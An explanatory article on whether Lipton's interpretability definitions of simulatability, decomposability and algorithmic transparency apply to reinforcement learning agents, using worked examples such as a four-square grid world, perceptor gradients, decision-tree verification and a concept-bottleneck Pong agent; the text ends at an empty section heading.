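# Applying simulatability and decomposability to reinforcement learning agents

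## What do the three definitions say, and what does a reinforcement learning agent consist of?

Interpretability, in machine learning, is the degree to which a person can understand how a model works. Most of its vocabulary comes from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that pair an input with the right output, and then produces one output for each new input, such as a diagnosis for a scan or a credit score for an applicant. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment such as a game or a chemical plant, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Three definitions of a transparent model are widely used in supervised learning, namely simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency. How they apply to an agent, which acts many times in a row and has more parts than a classifier, is much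 less settled.

The three definitions come from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a workshop paper by Zachary Lipton (2016), then at the University of California, San Diego. Lipton observed that researchers often called their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and that those who explained the term meant different things by it. He therefore separated the meanings by level. Simulatability concerns the entire model, decomposability its individual parts, and algorithmic transparency the algorithm that trains it.

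### Simulatability

A model is simulatable to the degree that a person can take the input and the model's parameters (the numbers set in training) and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. By this definition, an interpretable model is a simple one. This fits the common view that a sparse linear model, which multiplies a few inputs by weights and adds the results, is easier to understand than a dense one with hundreds of weights. People can disagree about what time is reasonable, but Lipton thought their answers might differ by only several orders of magnitude because human cognition is limited.

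He also suggested that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the computation needed for one output. These can differ greatly in a decision tree. Each inner node holds a yes-or-no question, and the answers lead down to a leaf, which holds the output. A full tree with ten levels has 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 nodes (511 questions and 512 leaves), but any one input passes through only 10 of them (nine questions and a leaf). A person can check a single output in a minute or so, but would have to read all 1,023 nodes to know how the tree treats every possible input. With ten more levels, the path grows to 20 nodes and the tree to 1,048,575. A dense linear model has no such gap, because every prediction uses every weight. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler and colleagues (2025) built on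 both subtypes when they chose proxy metrics, which a computer can measure in place of tests with people.

Since simulatability depends on size, Lipton concluded that no class of models is interpretable in itself, not even the usual candidates, which are linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees. A linear model with enough inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep tree could all be less transparent than a compact neural network. For example, a network with four inputs, three hidden units and one output has 19 parameters, which a patient person can work through with a calculator, while the tree above has 511 questions. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point for reinforcement learning, noting that a very deep tree may not be simulatable while a network with only a few hidden nodes may be.

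Researchers nevertheless label whole classes of models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compares sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and gives each method one primary label, with decision trees under simulatability and linear models under decomposability. However, it limits ordinary decision trees to a depth of six questions, which caps a tree at 127 nodes. The label "simulatable" therefore applies to trees within that limit, and a tree from another study would have to be assessed separately.

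### Decomposability

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. In a medical decision tree, one node might stand for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. In a linear model, a weight might stand for the strength of the association between one input and the outcome. The requirement on inputs excludes some very simple models. A linear model is not decomposable if its inputs are anonymous columns of data, or quantities that an engineer has built from many others and that a person would no longer recognise.

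Lipton warned against accepting this notion blindly, because a part can look meaningful and still mislead. In his example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether its inputs also include old age, infancy and weak immunity. If frail people get vaccinated more often and the model has no input for frailty, the vaccine can appear to raise the risk. A reader could understand every part of such a model, in the sense of the definition, and still draw a false conclusion about vaccines.

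### Algorithmic transparency

Algorithmic transparency is how well people understand the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians understand the shape of the error surface, the function that gives the model's error for every setting of its parameters. They can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on an unseen dataset, which gives some confidence in a system that has to retrain itself on new data without supervision. When Lipton wrote, deep learning's optimisation methods were powerful but heuristic, and no one could guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem.

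A model can therefore do well at one level and badly at another. Lipton added that humans have none of the three forms of transparency.

### Are the definitions nested?

In the influential survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) ranked the three definitions as levels, each containing the ones below it, so a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. A decision tree moves down these levels as it grows. A small tree with easily understood inputs is simulatable. One too large for a person to work through is still decomposable, but with further growth and more complicated features it is only algorithmically transparent.

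Lipton does not claim this, and his definitions do not support it. Anyone can work through a decision tree whose only test is whether feature 17 is greater than 0.4, but if nobody knows what feature 17 measures, the tree is simulatable without being decomposable. The 19-parameter network is another counterexample, since a person can compute its output by hand and still have no proof that its training would converge to the same solution again. Lipton also describes a trade-off between two of the levels. Deep networks usually take raw or lightly processed inputs, which keep their ordinary meaning, but their training is poorly understood. The training of linear models is well understood, but they often need heavily engineered inputs to match the networks' performance, and then they lose decomposability.

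The disagreement comes largely from a change in the definitions. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues count a tree as simulatable only if its features are easy to understand, which builds part of decomposability into simulatability. They also describe algorithmic transparency as the user's ability to understand how the model gets from an input to an output, which in Lipton's scheme is a fact about the finished model, not its training. Their account is not quite consistent, because they illustrate it with the error surface of a linear model, which does concern training. Billa and colleagues still use the altered definition, applying "algorithmic transparency" to models whose mathematical process from input to output is fully open. Under Lipton's definitions, a model that meets one must still be tested against the other two.

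### Interpretability and post-hoc explanation

All three definitions describe properties that a model has whether or not anyone explains it, whereas post-hoc explanations are added after the model is trained. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call interpretability a passive characteristic of a model and explainability an active one, and Glanois and colleagues adopt the same distinction for reinforcement learning. Common post-hoc methods include explanations in words, maps of the parts of an image that most affect the output, and lists of training examples that resemble the case being explained.

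These methods work on opaque models without reducing performance, but their explanations can be plausible and wrong. Lipton's examples include a reinforcement learning system by Samantha Krening and colleagues, in which one model chose actions and a second model explained the strategy in words. The second model learned from human players' explanations, so its training rewarded it for sounding like a human player. That training did not ensure that its explanations matched the reasons for the first model's choices.

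Lipton noted that the division is not absolute. Distillation, in which a simpler model learns to copy a neural network, falls on the border. If the copy replaces the network, anyone who reads it is reading the model that makes the decisions. If the copy only explains a network that stays in use, it is a post-hoc explanation and may be wrong wherever the two differ.

### The parts of a reinforcement learning agent

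The standard mathematical description of an agent's task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how states follow one another, and a rule for rewards. At each time step t, the agent observes the state Sₜ and chooses an action Aₜ. One step later, it receives a single number as its reward, Rₜ₊₁, and is in a new state, Sₜ₊₁. The probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto, in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, present this as a requirement that the state contain everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. Often the agent observes less than that. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an agent in a maze that sees a door and cannot tell which of several doors it is. Such an agent needs some memory of what it has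 seen, and a person trying to understand the agent has to understand that memory too.

Sutton and Barto illustrate the formalism with a robot that collects empty cans in an office. It has two states, high battery and low battery. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, recharge. The following table gives the whole process. α and β are the chances that a search leaves the battery level unchanged, and r_search and r_wait are the average numbers of cans the robot collects while searching and waiting.

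| State | Action | Next state | Probability | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | high | α | r_search |
| high | search | low | 1 − α | r_search |
| low | search | low | β | r_search |
| low | search | high, after a rescue | 1 − β | −3 |
| high | wait | high | 1 | r_wait |
| low | wait | low | 1 | r_wait |
| low | recharge | high | 1 | 0 |

The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. It is written π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. For the robot, one possible policy is to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low. A tabular policy like this one is a list with an entry for each state. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is typically a neural network, and its input may be an image.

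The reward function, the last column of the table, scores what the agent does. A reward function learned from data is called a reward model. Authors differ on whether the reward function belongs to the agent. Sutton and Barto always place it outside, even if it is computed inside a robot's body, because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. In Murphy's general picture, the agent computes its rewards internally by comparing its state with its goal. The choice affects what a person would have to understand before calling the agent transparent.

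An environment model is a rule that predicts the next state from the current state and action. For the robot, it would hold the first four columns of the table. Not every agent has a model of its environment's dynamics. Model-based methods learn a model or are given one, and can use it to plan ahead, whereas model-free methods learn a policy or a value function directly from experience.

An episode is one run of the agent from a starting state to an end, such as one play of a game. Some tasks have no natural end, and a plain sum of their rewards could be infinite. The usual objective is therefore the discounted return:

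Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + … = Σₖ₌₀^∞ γᵏRₜ₊ₖ₊₁

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. A rate below 1 makes earlier rewards count for more, and it keeps the sum finite if the rewards are bounded. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.99¹⁷ = 0.84 if it takes 17. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

The value function gives the return that the agent can expect. The value of a state, v_π(s), is the expected return from starting in s and following policy π from then on. The Q-function, q_π(s, a), is the same quantity when the agent first takes action a and follows π afterwards. Values satisfy the Bellman equation, which relates each state to the states that can come after it:

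v_π(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′,ᵣ p(s′, r|s, a) [r + γv_π(s′)]

A value combines the effects of the policy, the environment's dynamics and the rewards in one number, so it is hard to interpret on its own. Sutton and Barto give the example of an agent that moves at random on a grid of 25 squares and loses a point whenever it tries to leave the grid. One square gives 10 points and sends the agent to the bottom edge. With γ = 0.9, its value is only 8.8, because the agent is likely to bump into the edge afterwards. Another square gives 5 points but has a value of 5.3, because it sends the agent to a better position. A person who saw only the values could not tell how much of each came from the immediate reward and how much from later rewards.

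The last part is the learning algorithm, which updates the policy's parameters from experience. A supervised learner usually has a fixed set of examples, but a reinforcement learning agent's actions affect which states it encounters, and so which data it learns from. Murphy identifies three interacting random processes: the environment's states, the agent's internal states and the policy's parameters.

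Lipton wrote his definitions mainly with supervised learning in mind, because he started from the claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks and thought a broader scope would be counterproductive. The 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* adds the practical reason that supervised learning dominated real applications at the time. Both versions leave the extension to reinforcement learning to future work.

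## Can the definitions be applied to a whole agent, or only to its parts?

An agent has several parts, so anyone who asks whether it is simulatable must first decide what to simulate. Glanois and colleagues argue that researchers should apply the definitions to an agent's components, because applying them to the whole agent reveals little. They distinguish three components: the inputs and any processing of them; the models of the environment and the reward; and the decision-making, which covers the policy and the value function.

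Glanois and colleagues reason that a simulatable agent needs inputs, a reward function and a policy that are all simple, and sometimes a simple environment model as well. Few practical problems allow this, so nearly every agent would fail the test, and the result would not distinguish an agent with one opaque component from an agent in which everything is opaque. Assessing the components separately makes that distinction and allows a different definition to be used for each. One of their examples is perceptor gradients, a method that Penkov and Ramamoorthy introduced in *Learning Programmatically Structured Representations with Perceptor Gradients* (2019). Glanois and colleagues classify its inputs as uninterpretable but its reward function and policy as simulatable.

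They present the argument as an opinion and do not work through a case. A very small agent makes it possible to check.

### An agent small enough to simulate whole

In *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026) designed a grid world with four squares to study why decision trees are hard to train. The agent observes the coordinates of the centre of its square, where x is 0.5 in the left column and 1.5 in the right, and y is 0.5 in the bottom row and 1.5 in the top. It can move up, down, left or right. The goal is the bottom right square, where the agent stays once it arrives, and every reward is 0 except for actions taken there. A tree with a single test solves the task: if x ≤ 1, go right, and otherwise go down.

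The following table shows each step of an episode that starts in the top left square, assuming that each action in the goal square earns a reward of 1.

| Step | State (x, y) | Is x ≤ 1? | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 1.5) | yes | right | 0 | (1.5, 1.5) |
| 1 | (1.5, 1.5) | no | down | 0 | (1.5, 0.5), the goal |
| 2 | (1.5, 0.5) | no | down | 1 | (1.5, 0.5) |

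The last row then repeats forever. With a discount rate of 0.99, the return is 0.99² + 0.99³ + … = 98.01. The other starting squares take even less work because the agent arrives in one move, going right from the bottom left or down from the top right.

A person can therefore simulate this whole agent, including its rewards and its environment, in a minute or two. It is also decomposable, because the input x is a horizontal position, the number 1 marks the line between the two columns, and each move changes one coordinate by 1. So the definitions make sense for a whole agent, and this one meets them because all of its components are tiny.

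### The same agent with pixels

Suppose now that the agent receives a 64-by-64-pixel greyscale picture of the grid, with a bright dot in the middle of the agent's square. The input is 4,096 brightness values, none of which is the coordinate x. The policy needs either a new tree that tests pixels or a way to recover the coordinates from the picture.

A tree that tests pixels can still be small. If the picture is always drawn the same way, the tree only needs to check the two pixels at the centres of the left-hand squares. If either is bright, the agent goes right, and otherwise it goes down. Anyone can work through this policy in seconds, so it remains simulatable. But it is no longer decomposable in any useful sense, because the brightness of one pixel has no meaning apart from how the picture is drawn. If the drawing shifts by a few pixels, both tests can fail in every square. The agent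 then always goes down, and if it starts in the left column, it never reaches the goal. A reader could not foresee this from the tree alone.

The other solution is to keep the original tree and train a neural network to convert the picture into coordinates. The tree is as clear as before, but calculating an action from the input now takes thousands of multiplications, which nobody can follow in reasonable time. The other components may change too. An environment model that worked with pictures would have to predict 4,096 values instead of two, and a reward function that used pictures would need a rule for recognising the goal.

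The agent as a whole is not simulatable. Testing its components separately shows that the policy is simulatable once it has coordinates, and that the problem is the conversion to coordinates. This is good support for Glanois and colleagues, because an engineer then knows what to examine.

A person who looked at the picture could see which column the dot was in and use the tree to predict the action. But they would be using their own eyesight in place of the network's calculation, so the prediction would be right only where the two give the same result.

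### Perceptor gradients

Penkov and Ramamoorthy built agents divided in this way. A neural network, which they call the perceptor (ψ), converts images (the state s) into a few named quantities, or symbols (σ). A program (ρ) written by a person then converts the symbols into an action, a = ρ(σ). Training changes only the perceptor. They proved that a standard policy gradient method, which makes actions that led to high returns more likely, can train the perceptor for any program that produces an action in finite time.

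The first task was cart-pole, a common test problem in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right. The perceptor received four successive images of 32 by 128 pixels, or 16,384 numbers in total. At one multiplication every five seconds, a person would need almost 23 hours to compute a single weighted sum of those numbers, and a network computes many such sums.

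The program, on the other hand, fits on one line. It uses the cart's position x and velocity ẋ and the pole's angle α and angular velocity α̇, and it pushes right if

x + 2.25ẋ + 30.74α + 7.07α̇ > 0

and left otherwise. For example, with x = 0.1, ẋ = 0.2, α = −0.02 and α̇ = 0.05, the sum is 0.1 + 0.45 − 0.61 + 0.35 = 0.29, so the cart should go right. The program also looks decomposable. Each input has a name, and each weight shows how much that input counts.

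However, only some of the names were accurate. Penkov and Ramamoorthy used one labelled episode to correct for differences in scale and rotation that the task does not determine, then compared the perceptor's outputs with the true values. The position and angle matched closely, but neither velocity did. The controller can balance the pole without accurate velocities, so training did little to make the perceptor estimate them correctly.

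Suppose that, in the example above, the perceptor had set both velocities to zero. The sum would be 0.1 − 0.61 = −0.51, and the cart would go left. A person who simulated the program with the true velocities would follow every step correctly and still predict the wrong action. Assessing the components separately would not catch this error, because it would show only that the program is transparent and the network is opaque. The error lies in the connection between them, so an assessment by components also has to check that each quantity means the same thing on both sides of a connection.

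In a second task, an agent had to reach a chosen square and orientation on a grid of 25 squares. Its rewards are easy to work out: +1 for getting closer, +5 for reaching the square, +5 for turning the right way, and −0.5 for every time step. The program was a general-purpose A* planner, which searches for a short route by repeatedly extending the most promising partial route. It contains several loops, many conditions and a queue of candidate routes, and it runs a new search before every action. A patient person could carry out one search on a small grid, but it takes far more work than adding four terms. So when this work calls decision-making "simulatable", the term covers two very different amounts of effort.

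The planner also makes the boundaries between components less clear. To find a route, it has to predict where each move leads, so the decision-making contains an environment model. The four weights of the cart-pole program also come from a model of the environment. Penkov and Ramamoorthy calculated them from the physics of the cart and pole, simplified for small movements around the upright position. A person can apply the weights without knowing any physics, but needs the physics to explain why the angle has a weight of 30.74.

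### One step or a whole episode

A classifier's task is complete once it has calculated an output from an input. A policy outputs one action, which affects its next input, so "working through the calculation" could mean a single step or an entire episode. Researchers usually mean a single step. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, for instance, connects simulatability with how people understand a policy's actions given states. On this reading, nobody needs to simulate the environment, and a short policy easily counts as simulatable.

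But a reader can understand each step of a policy without knowing where it leads the agent. In the four-square world, "always go right" is simpler than the one-test tree. It takes the agent from the bottom left to the goal, but from the top left it takes the agent to the top right square and keeps it there. To learn this, a reader needs the layout of the grid as well as the policy. If someone moved the goal to the top left, the one-test tree would be just as readable, but it would never take the agent to the goal from any other square.

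Simulating an episode of T steps requires T policy calculations and T environment calculations if each action has only one possible result. With two possible results at each step, there can be 2ᵀ different episodes, or more than a million after 20 steps. Some tasks have no upper limit on the number of steps. In Penkov and Ramamoorthy's third task, the agent had to pick up a block of wood, and each attempt succeeded with a probability of one half, so it would need a second attempt half of the time and more than five attempts about 3% of the time.

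The environment is often harder to simulate by hand than the policy. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) studies controllers that consist of a decision tree. In its cart-pole example, the cart goes left if the pole's angle is at most −0.014 or its angular velocity is at most −0.201, and otherwise it goes right. The controller decides every 0.02 seconds, so four seconds of balancing take 200 decisions and at most 400 comparisons, which a determined person could finish in under an hour. But to get the angles and velocities to compare, the person would also have to solve the equations of motion 200 times, and these contain sines, cosines and fractions.

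A computer can do this for one starting position, but the question is usually whether the pole stays up from every starting position. Schilling and colleagues proved that such questions are undecidable for decision-tree policies even when the environment follows the simplest dynamics, so no algorithm can answer all of them correctly. With a limit on the number of steps, the problem becomes solvable but PSPACE-complete, and every known method for solving such problems can take exponential time in the worst case. These results concern the hardest cases, and many particular policies are easy to check, but they rule out a general method for determining a policy's long-term safety from its tree.

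König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, show what such a check involves in practice. Starting from the set of possible starting states S₀, they calculate the states the agent can reach one step at a time:

Sᵢ₊₁ = { f(s, π(s)) : s ∈ Sᵢ }

Here π is the policy and f is the environment's rule for the next state. In the four-square world, a person can work out these sets by hand. S₀ contains all four squares, S₁ contains only the top right square and the goal, and S₂ contains only the goal. This proves that the one-test tree always reaches the goal within two moves. The result depends on the starting states and the environment as well as the policy, so a person cannot establish it by studying the policy alone.

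In cart-pole, the state space is continuous, and the computer tracks regions of it instead of single points. The tests in the tree cut each region into pieces, one for each leaf that it touches. Each piece then moves according to its leaf's action, and the tree cuts it again at the next step. König and colleagues discard duplicates and pieces that lie inside others with the same action, but the computer can still run out of memory.

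To pass, a tree had to keep the pole up and the cart within bounds for 200 steps. None of the tested trees with nearly the highest possible return passed, and one could be verified for only 27 steps. A "safe" result is a proof, but the method slightly enlarges the regions to keep the calculation manageable, so it can report a safe tree as unsafe. The pole therefore did not necessarily fall at step 28. Still, a tree's clear tests and excellent average score gave no assurance that it would stay safe for a whole episode.

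Readable components made the check easier, because a tree divides the states along straight boundaries that a computer can handle exactly. König and colleagues also used the failures to retrain the policies, starting half of the new training episodes in the regions that led to failure. In cart-pole, the average number of verified steps rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, while earlier work on tree policies had verified 10. In a task where a car must swing out of a valley, 53 of 60 runs ended with a policy that provably reached the goal within 200 steps from every starting position. However, the method needs a known rule for the next state, which an agent in an office or a hospital doesn't have.

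### What follows from the coupling of the parts

Readable parts can form an unreadable whole even within a single step. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) uses complexity theory to measure how hard it is to compute explanations of ensembles, models that combine the outputs of several smaller models. Under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, computing an explanation can be intractable even if every small model has a fixed size. Explanations can be computed efficiently for ensembles of a small number of decision trees, but not for ensembles of even a fixed number of linear models. These results concern explanations of single predictions, so they do not transfer directly to an agent's components, but they do show that transparent parts do not guarantee a transparent combination.

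Decomposability is easier to apply to a whole agent than simulatability is. If every component is decomposable, and whatever one component passes to another has the same meaning in both, then the whole agent is decomposable, however large it is, but its behaviour may still be hard to foresee.

Mohan, Zhang and Lindauer (2023), in *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put more weight on the connections between parts. They describe the parts of a reinforcement learning system as coupled, and conclude that making the system interpretable means learning a policy that has at least one of Lipton's three properties. They offer no formal measure of interpretability, because such measures may be subjective and may vary between environments. Instead, they use decomposability to examine each method, asking whether the pieces into which it divides the problem are individually simulatable or make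 the choice of actions more transparent.

In practice, this is close to the approach of Glanois and colleagues. Mohan and colleagues, however, use "decomposability" in a different sense from Lipton. They define it as the property of a system that people can break into smaller subsystems and analyse separately. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends on them only in aggregate. This definition doesn't require the subsystems to have an intuitive meaning. A network might divide its input into ten nearly independent quantities that no one can name, and the result would be decomposable in their sense but not in Lipton's.

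Their definition does help explain why episodes are harder to understand than steps. In the four-square world, horizontal moves change only x and vertical moves change only y, so the environment has two independent parts. The one-test tree connects them, because the agent goes down only after x has passed 1. Someone who studied only y would see it stay the same for one step and then fall, and could not explain why. Mohan and colleagues are right that the parts are coupled, and in this case the policy creates the coupling.

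### Predictable and legible motion

One can also assess the whole agent without looking inside it. For work on reinforcement learning, Lipton referred readers to *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013), a study of how people interpret a robot's movements. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can quickly infer it from the motion. Dragan and colleagues modelled both inferences by assuming that observers expect a robot to act efficiently, keeping some quantity such as path length low. Their experiments supported the prediction that the two properties can conflict. If two cups stand side by side, for example, reaching straight for one is predictable, but curving away from the other makes the goal clear sooner.

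Neither property depends on how simple the policy is. Kohler and colleagues also describe a tree with two tests for the four-square world. In the right column it moves the agent down, as before, but in the left column it checks y and moves the agent down from the top square and right from the bottom one. From the top left, the agent reaches the goal in two moves with either tree, going right first with the one-test tree and down first with the two-test tree. If an observer thinks the goal could be either of the right-hand squares, the larger tree produces more legible motion, because a first move to the right fits both squares, whereas a first move down would be a detour on the way to the top right and so reveals the goal at once.

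In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) tested how well novice users could recognise a robot's goal from its movements. Exaggerating the movements to make them more legible helped up to a point, but beyond that the motion became confusing, and people were significantly less confident that they knew what the robot intended.

These properties depend on how a particular observer sees the agent's behaviour, so an opaque network can have them, and they are not forms of transparency in Lipton's sense. But they capture something about the whole agent that the component approach leaves out. A person who knows only the one-test tree can predict the agent's next move but not its destination. Knowing only the goal is enough to predict the destination, but not the next move from the top left, because both routes from there are equally short.

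*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* builds on the second kind of knowledge. It argues that people need an accurate idea of a robot's objective function to anticipate what it will do in new situations, and proposes that the robot demonstrate the behaviours that teach people most about that function. Reasoning from the objective avoids the long calculation of an episode, but it works only if the agent is good at pursuing that objective. For example, an agent that has learned to go right in every square has the same reward function as one that uses the one-test tree, so an observer who reasoned from the reward would wrongly expect the first agent to reach the goal.

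## When can a person read what an agent observes and what it predicts?

Decomposability requires inputs that mean something to a person, and an agent that learns from images starts without any. Designers can add meaning by giving the agent facts about objects, extracting the objects from the image, or making every decision pass through a layer of named quantities. An environment model has the same problem because it predicts the agent's next observation.

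### Inputs with names

The simplest approach is to give the agent its observations as explicit facts. In the blocks world, a standard test problem in which an agent restacks blocks on a table, these include on(a, b), meaning block a lies on block b, and clear(a), meaning nothing lies on a. A policy can then contain the rule "if a block is clear and lies on another block, move it to the table". Anyone can read this rule, and it works for five blocks or fifty because it refers to relations instead of particular blocks. However, somebody has to decide in advance which relations matter. The agent also needs a reliable source of facts, such as a simulator, because a camera doesn't provide them directly.

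When an agent observes images, software first has to find the objects in them. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that does this for Atari video games, the most common test environments in reinforcement learning. The tool gives the agent an object-centric input, which is a list of each object's category, position, size and colour. For Pong, a table-tennis game, the list has five entries: the agent's paddle, the enemy's paddle, the ball and the two scores. An agent that learns from images usually receives the last four frames at 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 brightness values.

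The tool finds objects in two ways. One searches the screen for known colours and uses simple rules about position. In Pong, for instance, the enemy's paddle has the same colour as the scores, but only the paddle appears between the white lines. The other method reads the 128 bytes of the console's memory. To find the relevant bytes, the team tracked objects on the screen while agents played and looked for bytes that changed with them. They also altered bytes one at a time and watched what moved.

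The memory method is about 50 times faster, which makes it attractive for training, but it does not extract objects from pixels. It also lists objects that are not on the screen, such as a Ms. Pac-Man ghost in frames where it blinks out, so a person watching the game would see less than the agent does.

When the tool was released, neural networks that detect objects in the images were less accurate than the method that reads them from the game's memory. The team compared them on seven games, using a score out of 100 that penalises both missed objects and false detections. The memory method averaged 93.9, the better network 77.3 and the other 31.5. Atari objects are only a few pixels in size, which makes them hard to detect. The clean lists of objects therefore depend on access to the game's memory, and a robot with a camera has no equivalent.

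An accurate list can also leave out something important. OCAtari counts something as an object only if it is small and the agent can interact with it, so the walls of the Ms. Pac-Man maze are treated as background. An agent can learn where Pong's straight walls are by playing, but a maze is much harder to work out from a list of ghosts and their coordinates. Every input would have a meaning, but the agent would still lack the information it needs to choose a route.

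The third approach is the concept bottleneck, a model that first computes named quantities, called concepts, from the raw input and then computes its output from those concepts alone. Some concept-based agents, however, also pass unnamed information to the policy through a side channel, so a person cannot tell how much of a decision came through the concepts.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) combined all three approaches, without the side channel, in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their agents start with a list of objects, which the team took from the console's memory. Fixed functions then calculate relations, such as an object's speed or the distance between two objects along one axis. The policy uses these values to choose an action. The team trains the policy as a small neural network, then distils it into a decision tree.

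The relations matter because a decision tree compares one number at a time with a fixed threshold. If a tree receives the heights of the ball and the paddle separately, no single test can determine whether the ball is above the paddle. The tree has to approximate the comparison with a series of tests, such as whether the ball is above 100 while the paddle is below 100, then the same for 110, and so on. If it receives the difference between the two heights, one test is enough. When the team removed the relations, the trees did worse in six of nine games. Neural policies did noticeably worse in only one, because a network can recalculate the relations internally.

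The agents scored about as well as pixel-based agents in most of the nine games, and better in several. In Boxing, however, the version with human-selected concepts scored 69.0, against 90.3 for the pixel-based agents. The team also simulated a poorer object detector that missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels. The agents still learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo, but the test used neural policies, so it does not show how well the trees would perform with such a detector.

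### What the Pong agent relied on

In Pong, a player moves a paddle up and down to hit the ball past the opponent, so a sensible policy would compare the height of the paddle with the height of the ball. When Delfosse and colleagues followed the path through their agent's tree for one moment of play, they found that the agent was largely ignoring the ball and using the vertical distance between the two paddles instead.

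This works because the game moves the enemy's paddle to follow the ball, with a small delay. The team let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the enemy's paddle and the ball every ten frames, and found a correlation of 99.6%. An agent that copies the enemy's height is therefore nearly always close to the ball's height. The team suggested that the agent relied on the paddle rather than the ball because the ball flickers on the screen. That explanation fits an agent that takes pixels as input better than it fits this agent, since the memory method keeps track of objects while they flicker.

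Prompted by the tree, the team made the enemy invisible while it kept playing, and tested the trained agents without retraining them. Their scores fell to about the level of random play. The pixel-based agents failed in the same way, although nobody had been able to find the fault by reading their networks. Post-hoc explanations had not revealed it either. Maps of the important parts of the image highlighted both paddles and the ball, but such maps show only that an object affects the decision, not how. They could not distinguish an agent that tracks the ball from one that mainly copies the enemy.

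To correct the agent, the team deleted the enemy from the list of objects and trained the agent again. The following table compares the agents. A Pong score is the number of points won minus the number lost, and a game ends when one side reaches 21.

| Player | Score in normal Pong | With the enemy invisible |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-based agent | 16.4 | about as bad as random play |
| Concept agent before the correction | 17.2 | about as bad as random play |
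| Concept agent after the correction | 17.5 | still plays successfully |
| Human | 14.6 | not tested |
| Random play | −20.7 | not tested |

The scores in normal Pong differ by less than their variation between runs, so ordinary testing would not have exposed the problem. The corrected agent succeeds when the enemy is hidden (second column) because its input never includes the enemy's position. It cannot aim away from an opponent it does not see, but it does no worse in the normal game because it learned to return steep shots that the enemy has difficulty catching.

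This is good evidence that decomposability is useful. The names let people notice that the agent was using the wrong object, design a test, and remove the cause by deleting one entry. Although every input of the first agent had a clear meaning, the agent still learned a rule that worked only as long as the enemy followed the ball. The readers were the researchers who had built the agent, so the case does not show how often an outsider would notice such a fault.

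### A readable tree over unnamed features

People can be able to follow the form of a policy without being able to interpret its inputs. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained agents on two Atari games with an image network that reduces each set of four frames to 16 numbers. They recorded the agents' actions over 1,000 episodes and fitted decision trees and two kinds of regression to the 16 numbers. Nobody knows what the numbers represent, so they are called feature 1 to feature 16.

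In one Ms. Pac-Man state, a reader gets from the tree's root to an action in three comparisons. Feature 13 is 6.81, which is more than 0.81, so the reader goes right. Feature 7 is 0, which is at most 1.97, so the reader goes left. Feature 11 is 11.71, which is at most 20.08, so the reader goes left again and arrives at action 7.

Qian and colleagues also prompted a language model to explain the decision by translating the numbers into a reason that made sense in the game. Its output was that the agent chose action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and features 7 and 11 were below theirs. The explanation didn't mention ghosts, pellets or corridors because the tree doesn't refer to them.

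The same method gives a very different result in LunarLander, where an agent has to land a spacecraft and the input already consists of eight physical quantities. In one state, the craft's vertical velocity is −0.580 and its angular velocity is −0.050. The tree checks whether the vertical velocity is at most −0.05, the angular velocity is at most 0.02, and the vertical velocity is at most −0.1. All three conditions are true, so the tree fires the main engine. This also takes three comparisons, but here a reader can see that the craft is falling and that the engine slows it down. If the tree had switched the engine off instead, the reader would have had reason to suspect a mistake.

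Trees with unnamed features could still perform well. In Ms. Pac-Man, the trees earned nearly the same returns as two of the three original agents. The third agent always chose action 8, so its tree was a single leaf and the comparison was trivial. In RoadRunner, the trees kept 98.9% and 102.7% of the returns of the two agents that used more than one action. In LunarLander, they kept between 45.6% and 81.8%. The games differ in too many ways to attribute this gap to whether the features had names, but the results show that a tree can perform well even if its inputs mean nothing to a person.

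Qian and colleagues cut off their printed trees after three questions, but the returns come from the full trees, so a person who reads a printed tree has not read the policy that produced the returns. In the printed tree, the leaf for the Ms. Pac-Man example covers 76,141 recorded states, and in 242 of them the agent took a different action. The full tree has further questions that can separate such cases.

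### What the ReShap study tested

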